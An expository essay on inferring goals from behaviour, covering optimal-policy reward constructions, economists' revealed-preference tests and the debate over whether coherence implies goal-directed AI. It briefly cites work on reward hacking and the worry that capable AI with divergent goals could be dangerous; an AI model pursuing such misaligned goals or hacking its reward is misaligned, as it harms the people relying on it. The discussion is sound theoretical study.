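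Skalse and Abate's characterisation accounts for both declines in the equal version. Suppose every policy reaches every state. A pair of policies can then be exactly optimal only if the two differ in a single state, since otherwise combinations of them are also optimal. That leaves 324 of the 3,240 pairs formed by the 81 policies, or one in ten. No set of five policies can be exactly optimal, because the size of an optimal set is the product of the numbers of actions allowed in the four states, and each of these numbers is at most three. The impossibility results have little bearing on goal attribution, however, because it usually starts from one observed policy, and every set of one is expressible.

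In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn from a reward designed by their program. They used a 4 × 3 grid with a goal square and a fire square, where moves slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were very cautious near the fire. A standard learning algorithm quickly found one of them under the designed reward, but settled on slightly different behaviour under the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The experiment shows that a strict ranking can produce a usable reward, though the faster learning is unsurprising because the designed reward already contained detailed information about the right actions.

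### Randomised behaviour

The characterisation, like the earlier argument about ties, implies that a randomising policy is never the only optimal one. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Any reward that makes this policy optimal also makes it optimal to play rock every time.

The conclusion also holds when policies are judged only from the start state. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains that any policy's visit counts are a weighted average of those of deterministic policies, so its value can't be higher than all of theirs.

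Uniqueness therefore excludes every agent that randomises in any state, even when rewards may depend on the action. Requiring only a non-trivial reward excludes just the agents that mix all their actions in every state. In the two-state example, an agent that randomises in s0 but always stays in s1 can have a non-trivial reward, but no reward makes its policy the only optimal one.

This exclusion comes from the model, so it is weak evidence that such agents lack goals. The usual reason for playing rock, paper, scissors at random is that an opponent would exploit any pattern. An MDP has no such opponent, because its transition probabilities don't respond to the agent's policy. Miura's thresholds, unlike a single reward, let a designer accept the even mixture and reject any finite list of policies with different visit counts. The designer does this by setting both a lower and an upper limit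 on how often the player chooses each move.

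## Consumer choice: how economists rule out constant utility

In economics, the counterpart of the zero reward is a constant utility function. Revealed preference theory infers what a consumer wants from what they buy at different prices. Instead of a reward, it uses a utility function, which gives a number to every bundle of goods. Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Classical Abstract Choice Theory*, a chapter of their book on the subject, divide every problem in the field into data and a theory, and ask which data the theory allows. The theory that a consumer maximises utility allows all data, because any purchase maximises a constant utility function. *Empirical Welfare Economics* (2021) notes that economists must therefore assume some structure, and that the most common choice is local nonsatiation.

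A utility function is locally nonsatiated if every bundle has a better one within any given distance of it, however small. The better bundle need not contain more of everything, and the consumer may dislike some goods. Constant utility fails the condition at every bundle.

### Two purchases that no such utility explains

Suppose there are two goods, which the consumer can buy in any quantity. At prices (2, 1), where the first good costs 2 per unit and the second costs 1, the consumer buys bundle A, which contains two units of the first good and one of the second. At prices (1, 2), the consumer buys bundle B, which contains one unit of the first and two of the second.

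| Prices | Cost of A = (2, 1) | Cost of B = (1, 2) | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | 4 | A |
| (1, 2) | 4 | 5 | B |

Economists say a utility function "rationalises" these purchases if, for each one, no bundle that cost the same or less has a higher utility. The amount spent serves as the budget, so the definition ignores any money the consumer had left over.

Constant utility explains both purchases. Forbidding only constant functions would not help, because the utility min(x₁ + x₂, 3) also explains them, where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of the two goods. This utility rises until the consumer has three units in total and is flat after that, so it isn't locally nonsatiated.

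No locally nonsatiated utility U explains both purchases. When the consumer bought A for 5, B cost only 4, so every bundle close enough to B was also affordable. For example, adding at most 0.3 units of each good to B brings its cost to at most 4.9. By nonsatiation, one of these affordable bundles, z, has higher utility than B. The consumer could have bought z but bought A, so U(A) ≥ U(z) > U(B). The same argument at the other prices gives U(B) > U(A), a contradiction.

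The strict inequality depends on the 1 that buying B would leave unspent. If B had cost 5, the nearby bundles better than B might all have been too expensive, and only U(A) ≥ U(B) would follow. Nonsatiation thus requires the purchased bundle to have higher utility than every cheaper bundle but allows ties with bundles of the same cost, whereas the strict optimality required of policies allows no ties.

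Whether nonsatiation is a fair assumption depends on which goods the bundle includes. A person can have enough bread and wine, but would usually prefer to pay 4 for them and spend the remaining 1 on something else. The consumer who is content with three units seems odd mainly because there is nothing else to buy.

### Afriat's theorem

With more purchases, a contradiction can involve a longer chain. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any chain in which each purchase cost at least as much as the next bundle would have cost at the time, and the last purchase cost strictly more than the first bundle would have. The purchases of A and B form such a chain, with two purchases.

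Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, which appeared in a journal in 1967, proved the central result. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it for any finite record of purchases as the equivalence of four claims:

1. Some locally nonsatiated preference explains the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
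3. There are numbers uᵗ and strictly positive numbers λᵗ, one of each per purchase, such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗpᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of purchases s and t, where xᵗ is the bundle bought at prices pᵗ.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains the purchases.

The step from the first claim to the second uses local nonsatiation to show that a purchased bundle is strictly better than any cheaper one. A forbidden chain would then imply that its first bundle is strictly better than itself. Without nonsatiation, the chain implies only that each bundle is at least as good as the next, which is true if they are all equally good.

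In the third claim, uᵗ is the utility of purchase t and λᵗ is roughly what an extra unit of money would have been worth to the consumer at that moment. For the purchases of A and B, the inequalities are u_B ≤ u_A − λ_A and u_A ≤ u_B − λ_B. Adding them gives λ_A + λ_B ≤ 0, which is impossible if both are positive. Requiring λ to be positive rules out constant utility, because if λ could be zero, equal values of u would satisfy the inequalities for any purchases. The size of λ is arbitrary, like that of a margin when the reward has no fixed scale.

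When the numbers uᵗ and λᵗ exist, the utility of any bundle x can be set to the smallest value of uᵗ + λᵗpᵗ·(x − xᵗ) over all purchases t. Suppose instead that the consumer had bought B at prices (2, 1) and A at prices (1, 2). Each bundle would have cost 4 when it was bought, while the other cost 5, so there is no forbidden chain. With u = 0 and λ = 1 for both purchases, the formula gives min(2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂) − 4. Both bundles have a utility of 0, and no bundle that cost 4 or less at either set of prices has a higher utility.

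Because the first and last claims are equivalent, *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) points out, maximising a concave utility has the same empirical content as the seemingly much laxer hypothesis of maximising a locally nonsatiated one. Nonsatiation excludes some behaviour. Also requiring the utility to be increasing, continuous and concave excludes no further finite record of purchases, and only narrows the choice of utility function. This changes with infinitely many purchases. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019) describes Reny's result that GARP still guarantees a utility function in that case, but not always a continuous or concave one.

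Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to test whether purchases are consistent with utility maximisation, recover the underlying preferences and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for utility. The preferences can usually be recovered only in part. According to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018), every locally nonsatiated utility that explains the data ranks one purchased bundle at least as high as another exactly when a chain of purchases leads from the first to the second. In the reversed example, the consumer could not have afforded either bundle when buying the other, so the data don't show whether the consumer prefers A or B.

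### Budgets and the domain of utility

Constant utility is as trivial as the zero reward, but excluding it produces a test that real shoppers can fail, for two reasons. First, economists can tell from prices which rejected bundles the shopper could have bought with money to spare. Second, utility depends only on the goods, a restriction comparable to state-only rewards. A bundle must therefore have the same utility at different prices, so purchases made at those prices can conflict.

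The conflict disappears if utility may also depend on prices. Let the utility of a bundle be its cost at current prices, p·x, as it would be for a consumer who simply enjoys spending. At any fixed prices, this utility is locally nonsatiated, since a little more of any good costs more. Every affordable bundle costs at most what the consumer spent, so every purchase is optimal and the function fits any record of purchases.

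Requiring a unique best bundle doesn't restore the test. At prices (2, 1) with 5 to spend, A is the only best bundle under x₁⁴x₂, and at prices (1, 2) B is the only best bundle under x₁x₂⁴. The economist can construct such a function for every purchase, as long as the consumer never buys two different bundles from the same budget.

This freedom is sometimes justified. Someone who judges quality by price might really want more of whichever good is more expensive, and would then buy A and B as in the example. An economist who calls those purchases inconsistent is assuming that prices don't affect tastes.

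A more limited dependence on spending is still testable. *Revealed Price Preference* lets utility depend on the goods and on total expenditure, with no fixed budget, but requires it to fall as expenditure rises, which excludes the person who enjoys spending. As Dziewulski and colleagues explain, the test compares prices instead of bundles. One set of prices is better than a second if what was bought at the second would have cost less at the first. The original purchases fail this test too, because A would have cost less at B's prices and B would have cost less at A's, making each set of prices strictly better than the other.

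Nonsatiation also depends on goods being divisible. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a consumer who can buy only whole units. At prices (3, 2) the consumer spends 3 on one unit of the first good, and at prices (2, 3) spends 3 on one unit of the second. Each time the other good cost only 2, so the purchases violate GARP. Yet the strictly increasing utility x₁ + x₂ explains them, because the leftover 1 could not have bought anything. This matters in practice because, as *Topics in Rational Demand* (2016), another chapter of Chambers and Echenique's book, remarks, most consumption goods arguably come in discrete units. Polisson and Quah proved that GARP holds again if the consumer also values some divisible good, even one the economist doesn't observe, because the consumer can then spend the leftover money on it.

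Some choices are not between quantities of goods. Dziewulski and colleagues note that constant utility explains all of these choices too, and they describe ruling it out by requiring utility to increase along some ordering of the options. Suppose a bundle lists what a consumer receives in each of two equally likely states of the world. At prices (2, 1), the consumer buys (1, 0), although (0, 2) costs the same. A single purchase can never violate GARP, but this one is ruled out if utility must be higher for a better distribution of payoffs, because (0, 2) offers an even chance of 2 and (1, 0) offers an even chance of only 1. The stronger requirement excludes more behaviour, and the economist has to justify the ordering.

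### Unique choices and complete choice sets

Economists have also studied the requirement that every budget have a single best bundle. The strong axiom of revealed preference, or SARP, tests for this. It forbids any cycle of different bundles in which each was chosen when the next was affordable, even if the two cost the same every time. Dziewulski and colleagues report that purchases satisfy SARP exactly when some preference with a unique choice at every budget explains them. Constant utility makes every affordable bundle a best choice, so the uniqueness requirement rules it out without a separate assumption of nonsatiation.

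The reversed purchases satisfy SARP. Under the utility min(2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂) − 4, many bundles tie, such as B and (0, 4) at prices (2, 1), but under x₁x₂ each purchase is the only best choice. A consumer who buys A one week and B the next, at prices (1, 1) in both weeks, satisfies GARP but violates SARP. Both bundles cost 3, and a consumer who cares only about the total quantity has no reason to choose the same one every time.

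GARP and SARP differ only when a purchased bundle cost exactly as much as another purchased bundle would have cost at the same prices. When prices vary, such ties are coincidences, so uniqueness excludes little that nonsatiation doesn't already exclude. Uniqueness matters more when a consumer faces the same budget repeatedly and varies their choice, because it excludes that behaviour, much as it excludes every policy that randomises.

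Richter's strict rationalisation, from 1966, allows ties but requires the economist to know all of them. The data list every option the consumer finds acceptable in each budget, and a preference must rank exactly those options best. Constant utility therefore fits only a consumer who accepts every option in every budget. Richter proved that such a preference exists if and only if the data contain no chain of options in which each was acceptable when the next was available, and the last was acceptable in a budget where the first was available but unacceptable. The result holds for any kind of option and doesn't require prices or divisible goods.

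Purchases, however, usually reveal only one acceptable option per budget, not the full list. If A and B were the only acceptable bundles in their budgets, no preference strictly rationalises the choices. If the consumer would have accepted anything affordable, constant utility is the right description. The economist must decide which bundles were acceptable, just as the observer had to decide which policies belong in Abel and colleagues' acceptable set.

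### How demanding the test is in practice

Chambers and Echenique (2016), in *Practical Issues in Revealed Preference Analysis*, begin with the objection that GARP is "all or nothing", because one small mistake makes a record inconsistent. Violations are very common in empirical work, according to Dziewulski and colleagues, and economists usually measure their severity with Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index. For a given fraction e, a rejected bundle counts as evidence only if it cost no more than e times the amount spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the violations disappear.

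For the original purchases of A and B, the index is 4/5. Under the utility x₁x₂, both bundles have a utility of 2, which is the most that a budget of 4 could have bought at either set of prices. The consumer spent 5 each time, and so wasted a fifth of the budget. Lowering e makes the test easier to pass, and at a low enough value any record passes, provided each purchase cost something.

The opposite worry is that consumers with no preferences pass too easily. Suppose a consumer faces the same two sets of prices and each time spends 5 on a random point of the budget line. The purchases violate GARP only if the consumer buys more than 5/3 units of the more expensive good both times. The chance of doing so is one in three each time, so the consumer violates GARP one time in nine and passes the other eight.

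Unequal budgets make this worse. If the consumer has 8 to spend at the second set of prices, the chance of a violation falls to about 6%. With 10 it is zero, because the larger budget contains all of the smaller one. Chambers and Echenique call overlap between budgets a very real problem, since expenditure often varies more than relative prices. Passing such a test shows little about whether the consumer has preferences, even though constant utility is formally excluded.

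More purchases make the test better at detecting departures from the theory. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) study randomly sampled budgets and calculate how large a departure must be for the test to detect it with a given number of purchases. They conclude that passing is informative only if the data are rich enough to rule out economically important departures. Experimenters can choose budgets that cross, while studies of everyday shopping, such as the scanner data in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025), depend on the prices shoppers happen to face.

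Many studies also treat different households with similar observable characteristics as one consumer. Those households shop at about the same time, so they face similar prices, and Chambers and Echenique point out that this weakens the test further. Combining households also makes a failure harder to interpret, since one household may prefer A and another B without either being inconsistent.

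## The reward that pays an agent for whatever it does

Requiring strict optimality excludes many policies when rewards depend only on the state. If rewards may also depend on the action, it excludes no deterministic policy, because an observer can always write down a reward function that rewards only the actions the policy chooses. The requirement therefore rules out the zero reward, but every deterministic system still maximises some reward.

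### One construction for every policy

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a short proof that every policy π is optimal for some reward. Let the reward be 0 when the agent takes an action that π sometimes takes in that state, and −1 for any other action. An agent that follows π always gets 0, and no total can exceed 0, so π is optimal. If π is deterministic, every other policy risks a reward of −1 from some state, so π is the only policy that is optimal from every state.

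For an agent that mixes all its actions in every state, the construction gives only the zero reward.

Adding 1 to each reward gives the indicator reward, which is 1 for the policy's own actions and 0 for all others. The two versions are equivalent if the agent acts forever, but not if the process can end. Suppose an agent in state A can either exit, which ends the process, or go to B and remain there, and its policy is to exit. Under the indicator reward, exiting gives 1. Going to B gives 0 at first and then 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 9 when γ is 0.9, so exiting is no longer optimal. With rewards of 0 and −1, exiting gives 0 and going to B gives a total of −1, so the original policy stays optimal.

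### A margin equal to the full range of the reward

Consider an agent that acts forever under the indicator reward. Following π pays 1 at every step, for a value of 1/(1 − γ) from any state. An agent that deviates once collects 0 and then follows π from wherever it lands, for a value of γ/(1 − γ). The policy's lead over any other action is therefore

1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) = 1.

The transition probabilities don't matter because every state has the same value. For "always switch" in the two-state example, the reward is 1 for switching and 0 for staying. Both states have value 2, and staying once and then always switching is worth 0 + ½ · 2 = 1, so the lead is 1 in each state.

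The rewards run from 0 to 1, so one deviation lowers the return by 1. A required margin of up to 1 therefore excludes no deterministic policy. A margin above 1, required in every state, excludes all of them if each state offers at least two actions, so no threshold admits some deterministic policies and rejects others. To prove that a margin above 1 excludes every policy, take any rewards between 0 and 1, and let V_min be the lowest value of any state under π. In that state, the policy's own action is worth V_min. Another action, with immediate reward r′, is worth at least r′ + γV_min, because no next state is worth less than V_min. The lead is therefore at most (1 − γ)V_min − r′, which can't exceed 1 because V_min is at most 1/(1 − γ) and r′ is at least 0.

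The margin in the weakest state reaches 1 only if every action π takes has reward 1 and every other action has reward 0. An observer who looks for the reward with the widest margin in the weakest state will therefore always choose this indicator reward, which just repeats the policy. For "go to s1", most people would write down a reward of 1 for being in s1, but that gives a margin of only ½, so the observer would not choose it.

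The choice of norm can change this. If the absolute rewards must sum to one, the indicator reward in the two-state example shrinks to ½ per action, and every policy can have a lead of ½. "Go to s1" can have a lead of ¾ in both states if the reward is ½ for staying in s1 and −½ for staying in s0. Neither "always stay" nor "always switch" can exceed ½. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore exclude those two, but only because of how the observer chose to measure the size of a reward.

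State-action rewards do restrict how an agent can rank policies. Skalse and colleagues analyse the same two-state environment, with an equal chance of starting in either state, and find that only 12 of the 24 strict rankings of the four deterministic policies can be produced by a state-action reward. For example, if "always switch" ranks first, "always stay" can't rank second. But behaviour normally shows only the top-ranked policy, and any of the four can rank first.

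### A small bonus breaks every tie

Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, studies what an observer can learn about transition probabilities from knowing the optimal actions for every reward. One lemma concerns ties. Take any reward r under which a deterministic policy π is optimal, and pay a bonus of ε whenever the agent does what π does:

r_ε(s,a) = r(s,a) + ε if a = π(s), and r_ε(s,a) = r(s,a) otherwise.

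Following π now earns an extra ε at every step, which adds ε/(1 − γ) to its value from every state. An agent that deviates at the first step and then follows π misses one bonus, so its value rises by only γε/(1 − γ). The lead of π's action over each alternative therefore grows by exactly ε. Leads that were zero become positive, so π becomes strictly optimal, however small ε is.

Under the zero reward, every lead is zero. In the two-state example, adding a bonus of 0.001 for switching makes "always switch" strictly optimal, with a lead of 0.001. Multiplying this barely strict reward by 1,000 gives the indicator reward, which has the widest possible margin, so the two differ only in scale. Giving the same bonus for staying instead makes "always stay" strictly optimal.

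The lemma also applies to rewards that already explain part of the behaviour. In the earlier example, an agent with three freely connected states goes from s0 to s1 and then alternates between s1 and s2. The reward (0, 1, 1) makes this policy optimal but leaves it tied with staying in s1. Adding a bonus of 0.001 for the agent's own moves breaks the tie in favour of alternating, while the same bonus for staying would favour staying. The state rewards explain why the agent avoids s0, but the bonus only encodes what the observer saw it do next.

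Ng and Russell's worry about rewards arbitrarily close to zero is more serious with state-action rewards. In the two-state example, near-zero rewards can single out any of the four policies if they depend on both state and action, but only two if they depend on state alone. Batra concludes that the rewards under which π is the only optimal policy come arbitrarily close to every reward under which π is optimal. Requiring strictness therefore removes only the boundary of the feasible set.

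The degenerate rewards form a small part of that edge. Batra shows that a reward makes every action optimal exactly when it has the form v(s) − γE[v(s′)] for some function v of the state. These are the disguised rewards built from Φ earlier, with v = −Φ. In the two-state example, v has two values and a state-action reward has four, so the degenerate rewards form a plane in a four-dimensional space. They are rare, but an arbitrarily small change to any of them can make any one of the four policies strictly optimal.

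The argument fails for state-only rewards because the bonus depends on the action.

### Almost every reward has a unique optimum

Ties are also rare more generally. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), a dissertation on which behaviours most rewards favour, includes a lemma that almost every reward has a unique optimal visit distribution from a given start. A visit distribution lists the discounted number of visits to each state.

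Two different visit distributions f and f′ have the same value under a reward R only if (f − f′) · R = 0. The rewards that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, which has zero volume in the space of rewards. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so all these hyperplanes together still have zero volume.

"Almost every" means every reward outside a set of zero volume. It means "with probability one" only if the rewards come from a continuous distribution, where any exact relation between them has probability zero. People who write rewards by hand rarely choose them that way. They often give 1 at a goal and 0 elsewhere, which makes exact equalities common. If each of three freely connected states is worth 0 or 1, five of the eight possible rewards leave the agent with more than one best state.

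Requiring a unique visit distribution is also weaker than requiring a strictly optimal policy, because it allows ties between actions with the same effect, such as "wait" and "stay", and between policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches.

More importantly, the lemma is about rewards, whereas goal attribution starts from behaviour. Almost every reward may have a unique optimum even though some behaviours are never that optimum. With state-only rewards in the two-state example, the unique optimum is always "go to s0" or "go to s1". But with state-action rewards, if the four rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution, "always switch" is optimal about 30% of the time, "go to s0" and "go to s1" about 28.5% each, and "always stay" about 13%. "Always switch" has probability zero of being optimal under the first kind of reward and is the most common optimum under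 the second, so the rarity of ties gives no independent reason to consider a behaviour purposeful.

### Redescribing the state

An observer could rule out the indicator reward by requiring state-only rewards, but whether this works depends on how the states are described. If the state also records the agent's previous position, as in the earlier example, there are four states, and a state-only reward can be 1 whenever the current and previous positions differ.

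Under "always switch", every later state gives a reward of 1. Switching takes the agent to a state worth 1 + ½ · 2 = 2. Staying takes it to a state that gives a reward of 0, from which it resumes switching, so that state is worth 0 + ½ · 2 = 1. The difference of 1, discounted by one step, gives switching a lead of ½. This is the indicator reward given one step late, and the same method works for the other three policies. The table shows the largest lead that each policy can have in every state, for rewards between 0 and 1.

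| Policy | R(s) | R(s,a) | R(s) with previous position recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to s1 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Go to s0 | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Always stay | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Always switch | 0 | 1 | ½ |

In the last column, "always switch" does as well as "go to s1". Recording the previous position is enough here because the observer can infer the last action from the two positions. If moves sometimes failed, the state would have to record the action as well.

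The restriction still excludes some behaviour, but not the same behaviour as before. With four states and two actions, there are 16 deterministic policies, including some that use the record of the previous position. For example, an agent might spend two steps in each position before moving on, but no state-only reward makes this policy strictly optimal. The agent has the same two options in s0 whether it has just arrived or was already there, so the same option must be strictly better both times. Only the four original policies, which ignore the previous position, can be strictly optimal. Recording one more step would allow the policy of spending two steps in each position to be strictly optimal, but would again exclude policies with a longer memory.

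### Does maximising some utility amount to having a goal?

The same construction is central to a dispute about advanced AI. According to coherence arguments, an agent with inconsistent preferences will make choices that are worse by its own standards, such as paying repeatedly to return to where it started. An agent that avoids this maximises expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Some people inferred that a sufficiently capable AI would pursue goals, and might therefore be dangerous if its goals differed from ours.

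Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the objection with a creature that twitches on the ground. Its utility is 1 if it does what it actually does in each situation and 0 otherwise, where a situation is the entire history of the world so far. This is the indicator reward, defined over histories instead of states. Shah concluded that maximising expected utility doesn't show that an agent has goals in the ordinary sense.

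Grace mentions two other utilities that would fit the creature. It might want the world to unfold exactly as it does, including its twitches, or it might be indifferent between all outcomes. Requiring a margin excludes only the indifferent version. Shah's argument works equally well with the remaining two, so the requirement doesn't answer it.

### Replies that restrict what utility may depend on

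Some replies limit utility to the state of the world at one moment. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, compares this with utility over whole trajectories. In his example, an agent pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If its preferences are over places, it has spent $150 to get back to where it was, but if they are over trajectories, it may like round trips, and no sequence of actions could show it to be inconsistent.

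Even then, Ngo points out, an agent that rates every state equally could behave in any way. Ngo considers ruling out preferences with too much indifference, but objects that this makes the definition subjective. Strict optimality is a more precise version of that rule. On its own it excludes no deterministic policy, because the indicator reward makes each one strictly optimal. Restricting the domain also excludes nothing by itself, because the constant reward remains in the domain. Together, the two requirements exclude "always switch" and the round trip, as long as the description of the states stays fixed.

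Ngo doubts that the level of detail in a state description can stay fixed. A traveller who returns to San Francisco is older, has new memories and may be sunburned, so they are never in quite the same state twice. People usually ignore such details, but the coherence arguments don't require an agent to. If states are this detailed, they include the agent's history, so a reward function defined only on states can give high reward to whatever the agent did.

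The restriction also rules out ordinary goals. Ngo gives the example of wanting to write a book that someone reads every year for a thousand years. There may be no single moment with enough information to tell whether the author succeeded. Similarly, a musician may want to play a whole song, not just play the last note while falsely remembering the rest. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions but stood by the broad argument.

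Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that the claim is empty without further constraints, and suggested improving it by limiting utility to what she calls instrumental reward functions. Roughly, these treat two situations as different only if they differ in what could happen next. This gives a principled answer to redescription. In the two-state example, the agent's previous position doesn't affect where it can go, so the reward can't depend on that position, and "always switch" remains excluded. The rule also excludes the guard who patrols between two posts, and it is harder to apply outside a toy model, where almost any trace of the past could affect something later. Unlike Shah, Kosoy read the coherence arguments as describing how to model an agent that is already assumed to have goals, rather than as a test for whether it has any.

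The observer has still more freedom if the agent acts on beliefs that the observer can't see. Ngo notes that, for any finite record of behaviour, some peculiar set of initial beliefs will then justify it. For example, an agent that stays in s0 might want to be in s1 but believe that "switch" doesn't work. Fixing the domain of the reward doesn't remove this explanation.

### Replies that appeal to simplicity

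Fernandez accepts Shah's argument but thinks it doesn't address when describing something as a utility maximiser is useful. Fernandez calls a system goal-directed if modelling it as a utility maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it, either because the prediction takes less work or because the description is shorter. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the twitching creature. A longer program makes the same predictions by modelling the world, assigning a utility of 1 to the consequences of the actual twitches and searching for the best action.

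This excludes the indicator reward for every policy. A description of that reward must include the policy itself, and adding the code that maximises the reward makes the description longer without improving its predictions. Strictness and margins don't reveal this redundancy because they measure only how well a reward separates the policy from other policies.

Rejecting the indicator reward doesn't determine which agents have goals, because another reward might describe the same behaviour briefly. In the two-state example, even "go to s1" fails Fernandez's test, since the rule "be in s1 next" is shorter than any program that plans. A goal saves space only when one short reward accounts for many different actions, as it would for an agent that reaches one corner of a huge maze from any starting point. Fernandez notes that changing the programming language alters the comparison by at most a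 constant. With two states and two actions, that constant could easily decide the result, and formal simplicity priors have the same problem.

Shah replied that the test based on ease of prediction partly measures the observer's ignorance. Many people without technical expertise predict their laptops best by treating them as if they wanted something, but they shouldn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. This objection is convincing against a test based on what helps a particular person predict, but less convincing against one based on description length, which doesn't depend on how much that person knows about laptops.

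In a comment on Grace's essay, Shah accepted that the coherence argument works if one assumes that the agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple. Shah thinks this assumes goal-directedness from the start. That is a fair description of the logic, but observers need some assumption of this kind, because without one they have no reason to prefer a reward for reaching s1 to a reward for each of the actions that lead there.

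### Replies that consider how agents arise

Grace replies that the argument should be about probabilities. Every behaviour may maximise some utility function, but pressure towards coherence can make some behaviours more common than others. This pressure can come from an agent that corrects its own inconsistent preferences, from designers or selection processes that favour success, or from competition between agents.

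For this to work, an agent must have preferences that are more than a summary of its behaviour. Grace imagines an assistant that offers to buy its user a $5 weekly gym membership, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evening. The user ends up paying $6 without being able to attend the morning classes. The assistant has a reason to change if it actually wants to save the user money and weighs that inconsistently across its choices, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence. Grace compares this to two couples in parked cars, one happy to sit there and the other unable to agree on where to go. The second couple will probably drive off once they agree.

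For "always switch", this makes the indicator reward a hypothesis that could be false. The agent might value switching, or it might prefer s1 whenever it is in s0 and s0 whenever it is in s1. If switching carried a small penalty, an agent with these alternating preferences would have a reason to stop once it noticed that it kept returning to the same state at a loss, while an agent that valued switching could continue. Both agents have behaved the same way so far, and the same strict reward fits both. They differ internally, or in what they do later under other conditions.

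Knowing where the agent came from helps in a similar way. If a designer trained it with a reward for time spent in s1, persistent switching is probably a failure of the training. If the designer rewarded switching, the indicator reward is the goal the designer set. Selection therefore gives the observer evidence from outside the behaviour being explained about which reward to expect, but it doesn't exclude the indicator reward in general.

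Grace thinks that agents under this pressure will usually become less conflicted versions of themselves. An agent that trades red balls for blue ones at inconsistent prices is more likely to settle on one price than to start valuing its exact sequence of past trades. This is plausible, but Grace presents it as a guess and doesn't know how strong the pressure is. Humans remain inconsistent in well-known ways after hundreds of thousands of years.

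Ngo's main objection is that nobody has explained what these internal preferences are. Ngo compares expected utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the points run out. Health points are related to real health, but they would be a poor guide for designing an artificial liver. Grace suggests that a preference is a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo replies that this also defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's construction applies again. The objection is strong against the claim that coherence arguments already identify an agent's goals, but weaker against Grace's more modest point, since the two couples in the parked cars differ even without a general theory of preferences.

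Shah and Grace ended up close to agreement. Grace distinguished agents that weakly have goals, with some drive towards something at least some of the time, from agents that pursue outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah accepted that there could be pressure on weakly goal-directed agents to become more like the second kind, but disputed that intelligence alone guarantees even weak goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises the resulting position: coherence excludes no behaviour, but it can push an agent that is already slightly goal-directed to become more so. An agent that is indifferent to everything has no inconsistency to correct, so this pressure gives it no reason to change.

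## Requiring one reward to explain behaviour in several environments

In a single environment, the indicator reward fits any deterministic policy. Observing the agent in a second environment can distinguish this reward from one for reaching a particular state, provided the agent has the same reward in both environments. Amin and Singh built a method on this idea in 2016, in which the observer changes the environment, watches the agent each time, and looks for one reward that explains all its behaviour.

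### Exchanging the effects of the two actions

In the two-state example, the agent has two buttons, labelled "stay" and "switch". It follows the policy "go to s1", so it presses "switch" in s0 and "stay" in s1. The state-only reward (0, 1) makes this policy strictly optimal with a lead of ½, and the indicator reward does so with a lead of 1.

Swapping the wiring makes "stay" move the agent to the other state and "switch" leave it in place. An agent rewarded for being in s1 must now press the opposite button in each state. An agent with the indicator reward presses the same buttons as before, because its lead is 1 however the buttons are wired.

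| Reward | Buttons in s0 and s1, original wiring | Buttons in s0 and s1, exchanged wiring | Where the agent settles after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for being in s1 | switch, stay | stay, switch | s1 |
| 1 for each original button press | switch, stay | switch, stay | s0 |

One further observation separates the two rewards. Requiring a wider margin could not have separated them, because the indicator reward has the wider margin under the original wiring. The test assumes that the agent knows about the new wiring. An agent that wants s1 but hasn't noticed the change would also press the old buttons, so the observer has to give it time to learn.

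### Three causes of ambiguity

Amin and Singh give three reasons why behaviour fails to identify a reward. First, a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal. Second, changing the reward's units, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, changes the reward values but not the behaviour. Third, the observer may have too little evidence.

They illustrate the third with an agent that takes the shortest path through a maze to square x. The agent might also value another square, y, but less than x, and its behaviour in this maze would never show that. If the observer moves the walls, the agent's new routes can reveal the value of y. In their example, the agent's route in a further maze shows that it prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11.

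More experiments help only with the third problem. Amin and Singh solve the second by rescaling rewards to a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. They prove that two rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states exactly when rescaling makes them identical, so the rescaling excludes no behaviour.

No number of experiments can rule out the zero reward, because each one adds inequalities that the true reward must satisfy, and the zero reward satisfies them all. Under Amin and Singh's definition of success, any answer therefore still counts as correct when the true reward is constant. They add that observers usually study agents they already believe have preferences.

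However, experiments can rule out every reward except the constant ones. Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and an agent goes to s1 under the original wiring and to s0 after the exchange. The first observation requires r1 ≥ r0 and the second requires r0 ≥ r1, so r0 = r1. An indifferent agent pressing buttons at random would probably soon produce a record like this.

### Choosing the environments

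Amin and Singh's first algorithm assumes that the observer can create any transition probabilities. It has two phases:

1. Pair up the states and connect each pair like the two-state example, so that the agent's choice shows which state of the pair is worth at least as much as the other. The winners meet in the next experiment, and so on until one state is left, which is the best. A similar procedure finds the worst.
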